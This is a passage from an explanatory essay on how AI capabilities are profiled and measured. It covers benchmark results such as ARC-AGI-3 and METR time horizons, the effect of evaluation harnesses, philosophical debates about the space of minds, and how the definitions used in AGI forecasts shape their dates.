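| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 57% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 46% |

All six profiles were similar, with strengths in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weaknesses in planning and in reasoning about objects and actions. This pattern is less certain than the levels suggest, though it fits the common impression of chatbots. The percentages in the last column barely differ for most dimensions, so the large differences in level come from how the analysis attributes right and wrong answers to the different dimensions. The three weakest dimensions were also the hardest to separate from other abilities.

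Prunty and colleagues also warn that the same demand level on two dimensions may not be equally hard. If a system has a level of 4 in language and 2 in planning, the gap might partly reflect a stricter rubric for planning. No question in the collection reached level 5 on any of the eight dimensions, so the high levels for knowledge are estimates of how systems would do on harder questions than the ones they were given.

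Comparing systems on a single dimension avoids the problem of different rubrics, and the newer models stand out in these comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 in planning, while the next-best system scored 2.37. Planning was therefore weak on average, but not obviously a weakness of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two Gemini 3 models scored about 5 at integrating and controlling information, compared with roughly 2 to 4 for the others. Scores for knowledge and language differed much less. Reasoning about objects and actions remained among the weakest areas, even for the Gemini 3 models.

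Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 workers in six fields, from warehouses to programming, about what their jobs require. Each worker chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they designed a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would most need. Problem solving and decision making were at or near the top of the choices in every field. For nearly every activity, workers gave the most points to planning, knowledge, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to do something). The systems tested were therefore strong in two of the abilities that workers want most and mostly weak in a third.

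To turn this into a suitability score for an activity, Prunty and colleagues chose to combine the abilities using a geometric mean, weighted by the workers' points. An activity that needed language and planning equally would score about 20, based on the average level for each, converted to the paper's underlying scale. The arithmetic mean would give 32 because it lets good language offset poor planning. These scores can help decide which activities to try first, but they are not chances of success, and Prunty and colleagues recommend a trial before any deployment.

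### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

Mathematics is now among the models' clearest strengths. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level problems, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. The human committee in the four-axis index scored 35% on a different selection of FrontierMath problems. Its roughly 40 members, outstanding undergraduates and experts, worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access, and the score counts every problem that any team solved. The gap would be smaller if the teams had had weeks. Astra's score leaves almost no room for Tier 4 to measure further progress.

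Until the summer, models that were strong at mathematics failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize adjusted the difficulty by testing the games on people, who can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that those two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, and OpenAI says it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

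GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% under the conditions in which Sol scored 7.8%, and 99.9% under more favorable ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's play with that of about 500 members of the public. Under the more favorable conditions, Astra used fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level, and about half as many on average. Models that understood a game's rules generally played it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize's researchers had expected models to need many more moves than people even when they won, because they would have to explore more.

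These results describe only the leading models. By November 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard had GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98%. Other new models were nowhere near them, although they did well on the older ARC tests:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
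| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-6.2 and DeepSeek's model are nearly equal in the first column but differ elsewhere in the table. The foundation models of 2026 therefore don't sit in one place, and smaller or cheaper models can be close to the leaders on one dimension and very far behind on another.

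ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of AGI. Unlike most workplaces, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move always has the same effect.

### One model, two harnesses

The difference between Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only its own written notes during a game. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its developer's features for managing long tasks. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets too long.

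| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

How much Astra reasons before each move greatly affects its score in the Standard harness but hardly affects it in the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness still beat its best Standard score by 34 points. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 for the whole test instead of $26,000, presumably because a model that remembers its reasoning doesn't have to repeat it.

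In a capability profile, this looks like a difference in memory. Both columns use the same model parameters and the same games, but they differ in how much of its earlier thinking the model can still use. A profile based on the Standard scores would show a system that is moderately good at unfamiliar problems, while the Provider Adapter scores would show a system that is better at them than people.

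The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different developers because it gives them all the same conditions. There is a good case for using the other harness to compare Astra with people, since a person playing a game doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize plans to publish both scores. It has also tested Astra in a third harness that lets the model write and run its own programs, but it doesn't treat those results as comparable with the human ones because the people had no such tools.

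Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. One widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement. Sol also gains from better memory, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping its reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score. Tripling 7.8% would still give less than 25%, so the harness can't account for all of Astra's lead.

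Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use, and reports warnings that Astra's records depend on heavy optimization of its prompts. Rivals can't use OpenAI's hidden reasoning features, but ARC Prize's rule lets any developer's model use that developer's own features. These criticisms apply more strongly to people who present 99.9% as a fact about the model alone.

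### Small gaps between the leaders

If a harness can move a score by 37 points, a lead of two or three points between models means little unless they were tested under identical conditions. The leading models now score close together on many tests. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* gives scores for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its rivals, including Astra, in October 2026. On the Vals Index, which weights several kinds of professional work by their share of the US economy, Argon scored 68.9% and Astra 63.1%. On GraphWalks, a test of following connections through a very long text, they scored 99.7% and 98.7%. They tied at 68% on a test of fixing security flaws in software.

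Argon dominates Astra on those three tests, since it is at least as good on all of them and better on two. It would no longer dominate if ARC-AGI-3 were added, because it scores 97.5% there and Astra's best score is 99.9%. But the harness could easily account for a difference of about two points, so whether Argon dominates Astra on all four tests depends on a detail of the test conditions.

The choice of questions can shift models' positions just as much. In the autumn, Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes a popular index of model performance, revised the index to include many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Chinese open models immediately lost tens of percent of their scores, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. These models may have trained on questions like the public ones, or they may be worse at ambiguous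 tasks. The revision added secrecy and ambiguity together, so the drop alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Using a computer and working for a week

On the four-axis index, the best models had just reached the level of skilled generalists at agentic work by the end of August. Tests of computer use are roughly consistent with this. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates ordinary software, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75.

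Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 doesn't show that it uses a computer as well as a person, even though people scored 72.4% on the original OSWorld, which is the human score in the four-axis index. OSWorld 2.0 is a newer version of the test, so the similarity is a coincidence. The people tested also had no experience with the software, whereas an office worker uses the same few programs every day. Astra still fails more than a quarter of its tasks, so someone needs to check its work.

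METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time it takes a person. In November 2026 METR published an update on abilities useful for AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

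A time horizon of a week doesn't mean that a model can reliably do a week's work. At a 50% success rate, half of the attempts at such tasks fail. The 80% horizon is shorter, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a model succeeds at half of all 40-hour tasks, and each halving of a task's length raises its success rate by ten points. It would then succeed at 60% of 20-hour tasks, 70% of 10-hour tasks and 80% of 5-hour tasks. The same model has a horizon of a week at one standard and less than a day at the other. (Real curves differ in steepness.)

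The hardest question is how far results on test tasks carry over to ordinary work. METR's older tasks mostly had answers that a computer could check, and developers train models most easily on such tasks. METR's updated time horizon plot therefore includes some tasks that depend on judgment. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The same report says that the lengths of the longest tasks are estimates, so the top of the scale is less certain than the part where METR timed people doing the work.

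Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues more broadly that these tests overstate the models' abilities. Naam finds that in OpenAI's internal data on real research tasks, the length of task its models completed at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. He thinks this is because test designers need tasks that a computer can grade, so they leave out the messy ones. METR's results on judgment are consistent with this. But the slower growth, seen at one company over four months, could also reflect staff giving the models harder work as they improved, since nobody holds the tasks fixed as METR does.

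The four-axis index has no axis for judgment. Its axes come from existing benchmarks, few of which test judgment. A model could therefore pass every human tier on the agentic axis and still be unable to design a useful experiment.

### Lasting memory and physical work

GPT-5's worst result in *A Definition of AGI* was a zero for storing new long-term memories, and recent tests give only indirect evidence of progress. GraphWalks scores near 100% show that models can navigate a very long text in their context window, but not that they will remember it the next day. In the workplace study, "semantic memory" means knowledge that a model already has, mostly from training. The study's questions are separate text exercises, so they don't test whether a system would remember a colleague's instructions a month later.

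ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, since a player has to learn each game's rules while playing. Astra did this partly by keeping notes, in its own shorthand, on where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. But each set of notes belonged to a single game, and what Astra learned didn't change the model itself.

Notes can carry knowledge from one system to another. Agno, a company that makes software for building AI agents, tested its own approach to this on ARC-AGI-3's public games, which are easier than the private ones that ARC Prize uses for its scores. Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each scored 89% when given material from GPT-5.6's runs. This is a promising way to build a useful assistant, but the games are small enough for a few pages of notes to cover the rules. Someone who has worked in an office for a year has learned many things that they'd struggle to write down, and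 it isn't clear how well saved notes could replace that knowledge.

Nearly all of this leaves out physical work. A model can plan a route or reason about whether a hidden object still exists without moving anything. Prunty and colleagues left out physical abilities, which earlier lists of human work skills included, because they considered them inapplicable to the AI systems they had in mind. Yet the workers they surveyed in warehouses, manufacturing and repair rated tool use much more important than other workers did. For those jobs, a high suitability score would mean only that a system could do the mental part of the work.

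The paper cites evidence that otherwise capable systems remain unreliable at perceiving and acting in realistic, visually complicated surroundings. The OECD's mid-2025 rating of 2 out of 5 for manipulation is older and describes factory robot arms, not foundation models. So we can place the leading models on mathematics to within a few points, but we have no comparable score for picking up a cup.

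## Do current models cover only a small region of the space?

People who say that today's models cover only a small region of the space of intelligence may mean that models have only a few of the abilities people have, that models can handle only a few of the tasks and environments that exist, or that models are all much the same kind of mind among a vast range of possible kinds. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a program that passed every test people can pass would have all the abilities we know how to test, but it would still be one kind of mind.

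The claim about human abilities was reasonable in 2023 but is hard to defend for the best models of late 2026, although they still have some important gaps. The claim about tasks is true if we count every possible task, but then it's just as true of people. Nobody can test the claim about possible minds yet.

### How much of the space is 80%?

Whether a region is small depends on how we measure it. Suppose we score ten abilities from 0 to 1 and treat the scores as the side lengths of a ten-dimensional box. The box sits in the corner of a cube whose sides are all 1, and its volume is the product of the ten scores.

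| Profile | Mean score | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten abilities | 80% | 11% |
| 57% on all ten | 57% | 0.4% |
| 50% on all ten | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100% on nine, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 0% |

*A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 an average score of 57% but a zero for long-term memory storage, so GPT-5 filled none of the cube. The share of the cube a system fills also shrinks as researchers add dimensions. A system that scores 80% on everything fills 51% of a three-dimensional cube but only 2% of an 18-dimensional one.

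The box contains every combination of demands that the system can meet. Its volume is the share of tasks the system can do if every task draws on all ten abilities and the demands are spread evenly over the cube, but real tasks don't meet these conditions. If each task needed only two of the ten abilities, the system with 80% on everything could do 64% of tasks. The system with a zero could do 80%, because 36 of the 45 possible pairs leave out the missing ability.

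The volume also depends on where each scale ends. If test designers added harder questions until every scale was twice as long, a score of 80% would become 40%, and the same system's share of the cube would fall from 11% to 0.01%. Such volumes mean little unless the scales have real units and a natural maximum, and most capability scales have neither.

The abilities would also have to be independent. A person at the median on ten abilities fills only about a thousandth of the cube, but if the abilities correlate at 0.5, that person beats one in eleven people on all ten. Much of the cube consists of combinations that are rare or perhaps impossible, such as brilliant legal reasoning with no grasp of language, so a system lacks little by not filling those parts.

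### Do models have only a few human abilities?

Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they look for breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no individual person has either.

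Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers and say that the leading models have reached the lower two. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation, good enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by text alone. (In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.) The middle tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary science, which very few people achieve.

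Their standard is a single person, not all people combined. This is fair, since a surgeon who can't restore a violin is still intelligent. But it also means that "human cognition" can refer to regions of very different sizes. A leading model already covers more subjects than any one person knows. Matching the best person at each task is much harder, and a model that falls short of that may still cover more than you or I do.

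Chen and his co-authors' case in *Nature* is weakest on the role of the body. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They see an anthropocentric bias in the objection that language models can't move or handle things, and they point out that Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him less intelligent. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary of the article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story replies that their own definition is anthropocentric. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, a system without a body can't do everything on the list. Hawking also grew up with a working body, so his case shows only that a person can lose movement and stay intelligent. It doesn't show that a mind can do without physical experience from the start.

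Another commenter, the philosopher Tim Maudlin, objects to judging intelligence by behavior at all. In principle, an enormous look-up table could contain a good reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. This is a strong objection to the claim that models have minds like ours, but a weaker one to the claim that they have a wide range of capabilities. A table that gave good answers to everything would get the same test scores as an intelligent person, even though it would be a very different kind of thing.

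### Benchmarks and real flexibility

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and his co-authors confuse benchmark scores with general intelligence. They say the term originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers can train models on similar questions. *Turing cycles*, another reply, posted on February 6, 2026, points out that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", which many people treat as the name of a specific milestone.

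The most useful evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give a confident answer. A test that scored only the verdicts would have missed these differences. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical tests in which models still answered correctly after researchers removed key information, which suggests the models weren't relying on the information the questions were supposed to test.

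Some of their other evidence is out of date. They say that models struggle with long tasks, but the best models can now finish some tasks that take a person about a week. They also cite a 2025 forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That forecast is weak evidence about later models, and companies can take years to reorganize their work around a new technology. But the point about judgment still seems right, since when models designed AI tests, METR's staff found none of them useful.

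The best reason to doubt that models are confined to a small part of human cognition is that some gaps have closed quickly. Until summer 2026, it was reasonable to list exploring an unfamiliar world as a human ability that models lacked. In September, GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games made that claim out of date.

However, developers are most likely to close the gaps that have tests. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't show that models are improving equally fast at things nobody measures. Long-term learning has improved more slowly, and saved notes are only a partial substitute for it. There is also little evidence that foundation models can do physical work well. Language models learn largely from text, while a child spends years handling objects before learning to read. In a Brookings Institution essay, *The myth of the monolith*, Kerry and Mishra (2025) note that vision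 goes back more than 500 million years and language perhaps 50,000 to 200,000. Text may therefore be a poor record of skills that our ancestors had long before they could talk.

### Will the architecture keep the gaps open?

Some researchers think the remaining gaps are a consequence of how language models work. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that the field has settled too early on autoregressive models, which produce an answer piece by piece and predict each piece from the ones before it. One of the co-authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. They repeat his argument that errors in such models build up exponentially. If each piece has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that an answer of n pieces contains no error is:

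P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each piece of an answer had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 pieces would be error-free 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 pieces 0.005% of the time.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the answer. People writing long reports also make mistakes, but they notice and fix some of them. If models can do the same, the length of the answer matters much less. Their success at some week-long tasks suggests that they often can. Goldfeder and colleagues would prefer systems with a world model, an internal simulation of how things behave that they can use to test plans before acting. Such systems may well be better at physical work, but the formula doesn't show that language models can't become good at it.

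Researchers could test the claim about human abilities with the secret tests that Burnell's team at Google DeepMind proposed for its ten faculties. If a model beat the median adult on nearly all of them, including weeks-long tests of learning, the claim would be false for everything except physical skill. If models did well on familiar benchmarks but failed half of the secret tests, the claim would look much stronger.

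### Do models handle only a few of the possible tasks?

Goldfeder and colleagues believe that people aren't general either. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, such as walking, planning and recognizing what we see. We think of these as easy and of chess as hard, but chess has proved easier for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Their favorite example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. Programs that aren't particularly difficult to write can beat him, so they argue that we call him good at chess only because humans in general are bad at it.

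In December 2025, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind objected that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so in practice we can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

A system with a fixed amount of memory can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Consider the task of sorting every string of five typed characters into "yes" and "no". Five characters take up 40 bits in a computer, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible strings and 2^(1.1 trillion) ways to sort them. A system with a trillion bits of memory can be in at most 2^(1 trillion) different states, so it could learn fewer than one in 2^(99 billion) of these sorting rules.

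But almost all of these rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. If every possible task counts equally, people, language models and chess programs all cover almost none of the space, so we can't use the claim to judge which of them is more general. Hassabis's argument doesn't separate people from models either, because a language model that can write and run programs could also compute anything computable, given unlimited time and memory.

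The claim is more interesting if we count only tasks that matter to someone. Kerry and Mishra collected data on over 20,000 tasks from Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best results on AI benchmarks. The tasks included predicting the properties of molecules, sharpening video and controlling robots, and language models were only one part of what the data covered. In October 2025, most systems for self-driving cars and medical imaging were still specialized. But Kerry and Mishra also report that companies were beginning to use generative AI for jobs that once needed separate systems, such as fraud detection.

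We can't measure the size of the region by counting entries in that collection. Researchers create benchmarks where data are easy to find, and ten benchmarks for recognizing objects may cover less of the space than one for running a household. Still, the collection's variety is a reason not to treat the usual language-model tests as a fair sample of what AI could do.

### Specialists and generalists

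Goldfeder and colleagues think the best systems will continue to be specialists. A system with limited resources has less to spend on each task as it takes on more of them, and training on one task can make a model worse at another. They therefore doubt that one AI could predict protein structures and fold laundry as well as two systems built for those jobs.

This depends on how much the tasks have in common. A student who learns algebra may do better at physics than one who skips it. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared training can help when tasks have a common structure. They also make an exception for general models that specialize internally, for example by sending different questions to different parts of the network. Such specialization is sensible engineering, but the exception makes their prediction hard to refute. If a general model matched AlphaFold at predicting protein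 shapes, they could say that it had specialized internally.

They would rather measure how quickly a system learns than how many things it can already do. Their goal, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can learn to beat people at anything people can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't do. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, except that they refuse to call it general and don't want human performance as the benchmark.

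Measuring how quickly models learn could greatly change the size of the region. Two models that can't read a particular kind of medical scan would score the same on a test of current ability, even if one could learn to in a day of extra training and the other never could. But speed of learning still has to be averaged over some set of tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Researchers would therefore still have to choose weights, but for the tasks a system should learn instead of for its current skills.

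To test the claim about tasks, researchers would first have to agree on a list of tasks, such as everything people do for pay. They could then draw a random sample, including physical and poorly defined tasks, and give a general model a fixed amount of time to learn each one. If the model matched trained people or specialized programs on most of the sample, the claim would be false for that list. The claim would still be true of any model if the list were all computable tasks.

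### Are today's models only a few of the possible minds?

In 1984, the philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote an essay called "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Shanahan explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) that this space includes every mind that has evolved on Earth, any that exist elsewhere, those that could have evolved but never did, and any we might build. Sloman wanted to understand how these minds differ, not to rank them. In a later work, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he urges researchers to study many kinds of minds and their niches, meaning the requirements each kind has to meet. A mind that suits one niche may be useless in another. He also expects the space to have sharp breaks, so there may be no gradual path from one design to the next.

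Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew a well-known picture of this space. In his essay on Read the Sequences, all of humanity fits into a tiny dot, because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ too much. The rest of the diagram is for other minds, including AI systems stranger than anything our descendants might become. The picture is a good reminder that "artificial intelligence" covers more than one kind of mind, but Yudkowsky chose the size of the dot himself and gives no scale.

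It's difficult to see how to measure what share of possible minds current models make up. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and argues that there are infinitely many. We can't give them all the same weight, because any weight above zero would add up to infinity, so we would have to count some minds more than others. Legg and Hutter faced the same problem with environments.

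### Levin's continuum

The biologist Michael Levin starts from what real systems can do. He studies how cells and tissues pursue goals without a brain, as when an animal regrows a missing part. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) uses his work to describe intelligence as a space of competencies instead of a threshold. Systems differ in size, material, how far ahead they act, how their memory works and how they pursue goals. A bacterium, a flatworm, an immune system, a crow, a child and a language model have different places in this space.

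Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that the idea will remain a vague metaphor without ways to measure it. They propose a profile for AI systems that covers traits such as how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and how easily a user can talk it out of a correct answer. These traits are worth measuring, but we can't use them to measure how far a language model is from a flatworm, because a flatworm doesn't answer questions. They also say that such different systems need different tests, but without shared tests we can't put the systems on the same axes or calculate the distance between them.

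*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin also co-authored, does put very different systems on the same axes. One of its diagrams plots them by computational complexity, interaction with other agents, and agency. Animals are spread along most of the agency axis, whereas artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, with a large gap beside them. This is probably the clearest case that today's AI occupies a small region of the space of possible minds.

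The gap depends heavily on how they define agency, which is how much a system's own choices affect its survival:

Agency = |∂J/∂π|, where J(π) = the expected total of V over a period of time

V measures how far the system is from falling apart, and π is its rule for choosing actions. J is the total safety margin the system can expect from following that rule. If changing the rule would change J a lot, the system has high agency. For example, a bacterium that stops swimming towards food will starve, whereas a chatbot that gives terrible answers continues to exist, and its developer can pause, copy or restart it without loss.

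By this definition, a brilliant planner with nothing at stake has almost no agency. Neither does a clear-thinking patient on life support, because the patient's survival depends on other people. So the diagram shows that AI systems, unlike animals, don't have to keep themselves alive, but it doesn't show that they have few abilities.

We can't measure a volume from the diagram either. Solé and colleagues position the systems only relative to each other and call the space "non-metric", which means the distances in it aren't measurements. They also say that some of the dimensions depend on each other. An empty area might therefore represent minds that are impossible, that evolution never happened to produce, or that no engineer has tried to build. They see the gaps as clues to all three, but we can't tell from a gap's size which explanation is right.

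### How alike are current models?

Today's models are likely to be similar. Most of the leading ones are autoregressive, and their developers train them on much of the same text. Their test scores tend to rise and fall together. Goldfeder and colleagues worry that shared tools and benchmarks push everyone towards the same design, which may be better than similar designs but worse than a very different one that nobody is exploring.

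But similar scores don't prove that two models work in the same way, as Maudlin's look-up table shows. Different scores don't prove that they work differently either, because a large and a small version of one model can score very differently. To place models in a space of minds, we would need to compare their internal procedures, and researchers have no agreed measure of how similar two procedures are. They also have no list of the possible minds that don't exist, so nobody can test the claim about possible minds yet, however likely it seems.

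Researchers could test a smaller claim, that current models are alike because they share an architecture. They could train several architectures on the same data, and train one architecture on very different datasets, such as text, video and data from a robot handling objects. If the models' strengths and weaknesses changed mainly with the data, replacing the autoregressive design wouldn't by itself make models' capabilities much more varied.

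## What does the choice of dimensions change in forecasts?

A forecast of "general" AI gives a date by which some system will reach a certain region of the capability space, but forecasters define that region differently. Some require only software engineering, others require every kind of desk work, and one popular definition also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Their dates range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they are forecasting different things.

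### What each forecast requires

The AI Futures Project, a group best known for the 2025 scenario "AI 2027", forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition includes no ability outside software. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028, meaning he thought the automated coder was as likely to arrive before then as after. Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

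Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from volunteers, has two questions about general AI, and each lists four conditions:

| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a text-only Turing test | pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose it |
| Knowledge and common sense | 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad knowledge test |
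| Technical skill | beat 75% of students on the SAT mathematics section | solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Other | explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a complex model car from written instructions |

A single system has to meet all four conditions. In the wording Matuschak copied into his notes, it must be unified enough to explain its reasoning on a mathematics problem or describe its progress in the game. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the strong one.

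Some of these conditions have little to do with how capable a system is. The weak version allows no more than nine SAT exams in the training data. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more, so a developer might have to train a special model to qualify. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the strong version is too strict because robotics lags behind, so an AI that could do most remote jobs might still fail. It also argues that the strong version is too loose because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insights.

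The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much broader definition. In *every* mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. For example, a system that outperformed nearly every programmer, lawyer and accountant but was a mediocre counselor wouldn't qualify.

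The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median year is 2050, but this assumes that they do agree by 2100, a condition people leave out when they quote only the year. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

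The AI Futures Project published the newest major forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on November 10. It forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, one so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and so could automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

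| Forecast | Milestone | What it needs | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | automated coder | software engineering | mid-2028 or mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | weakly general AI | conversation, common sense, school mathematics, a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI | conversation, knowledge, programming, robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI | every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
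| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | AI research | probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | top-expert-dominating AI | virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

These rows differ in both who made the forecast and what they forecast, so it helps to compare one group's answers to different questions. The institute's experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030 and to reach AGI by 2050. The panel's superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2028 and 2047. Each group's dates are about two decades apart, partly because AGI covers more than software, but also because the AGI question sets a higher standard of performance and a limit on cost.

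Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because forecasts also differ when the definition is fixed. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048 on Metaculus's definition. The Metaculus crowd now thinks it more likely than not by the end of 2032. New evidence can also move one person's date by years. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* recounts that Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027 after a single report in November.

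Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". The report grades its predictions every year, and scored last year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report's grading rule is to check every condition in a prediction, not just the easiest, but that "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

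### Ten abilities at once

A system meets an all-round definition only when it has every ability on the list. Suppose the list has ten abilities, and each has a 90% chance of reaching human level by some year. The chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 35%, if they are independent, but 90% if they always arrive together.

The table fills in the values between these extremes. It assumes that the progress of each ability follows a bell curve and that every pair has the same correlation:

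| Correlation between abilities | Chance that all ten reach human level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 74% |
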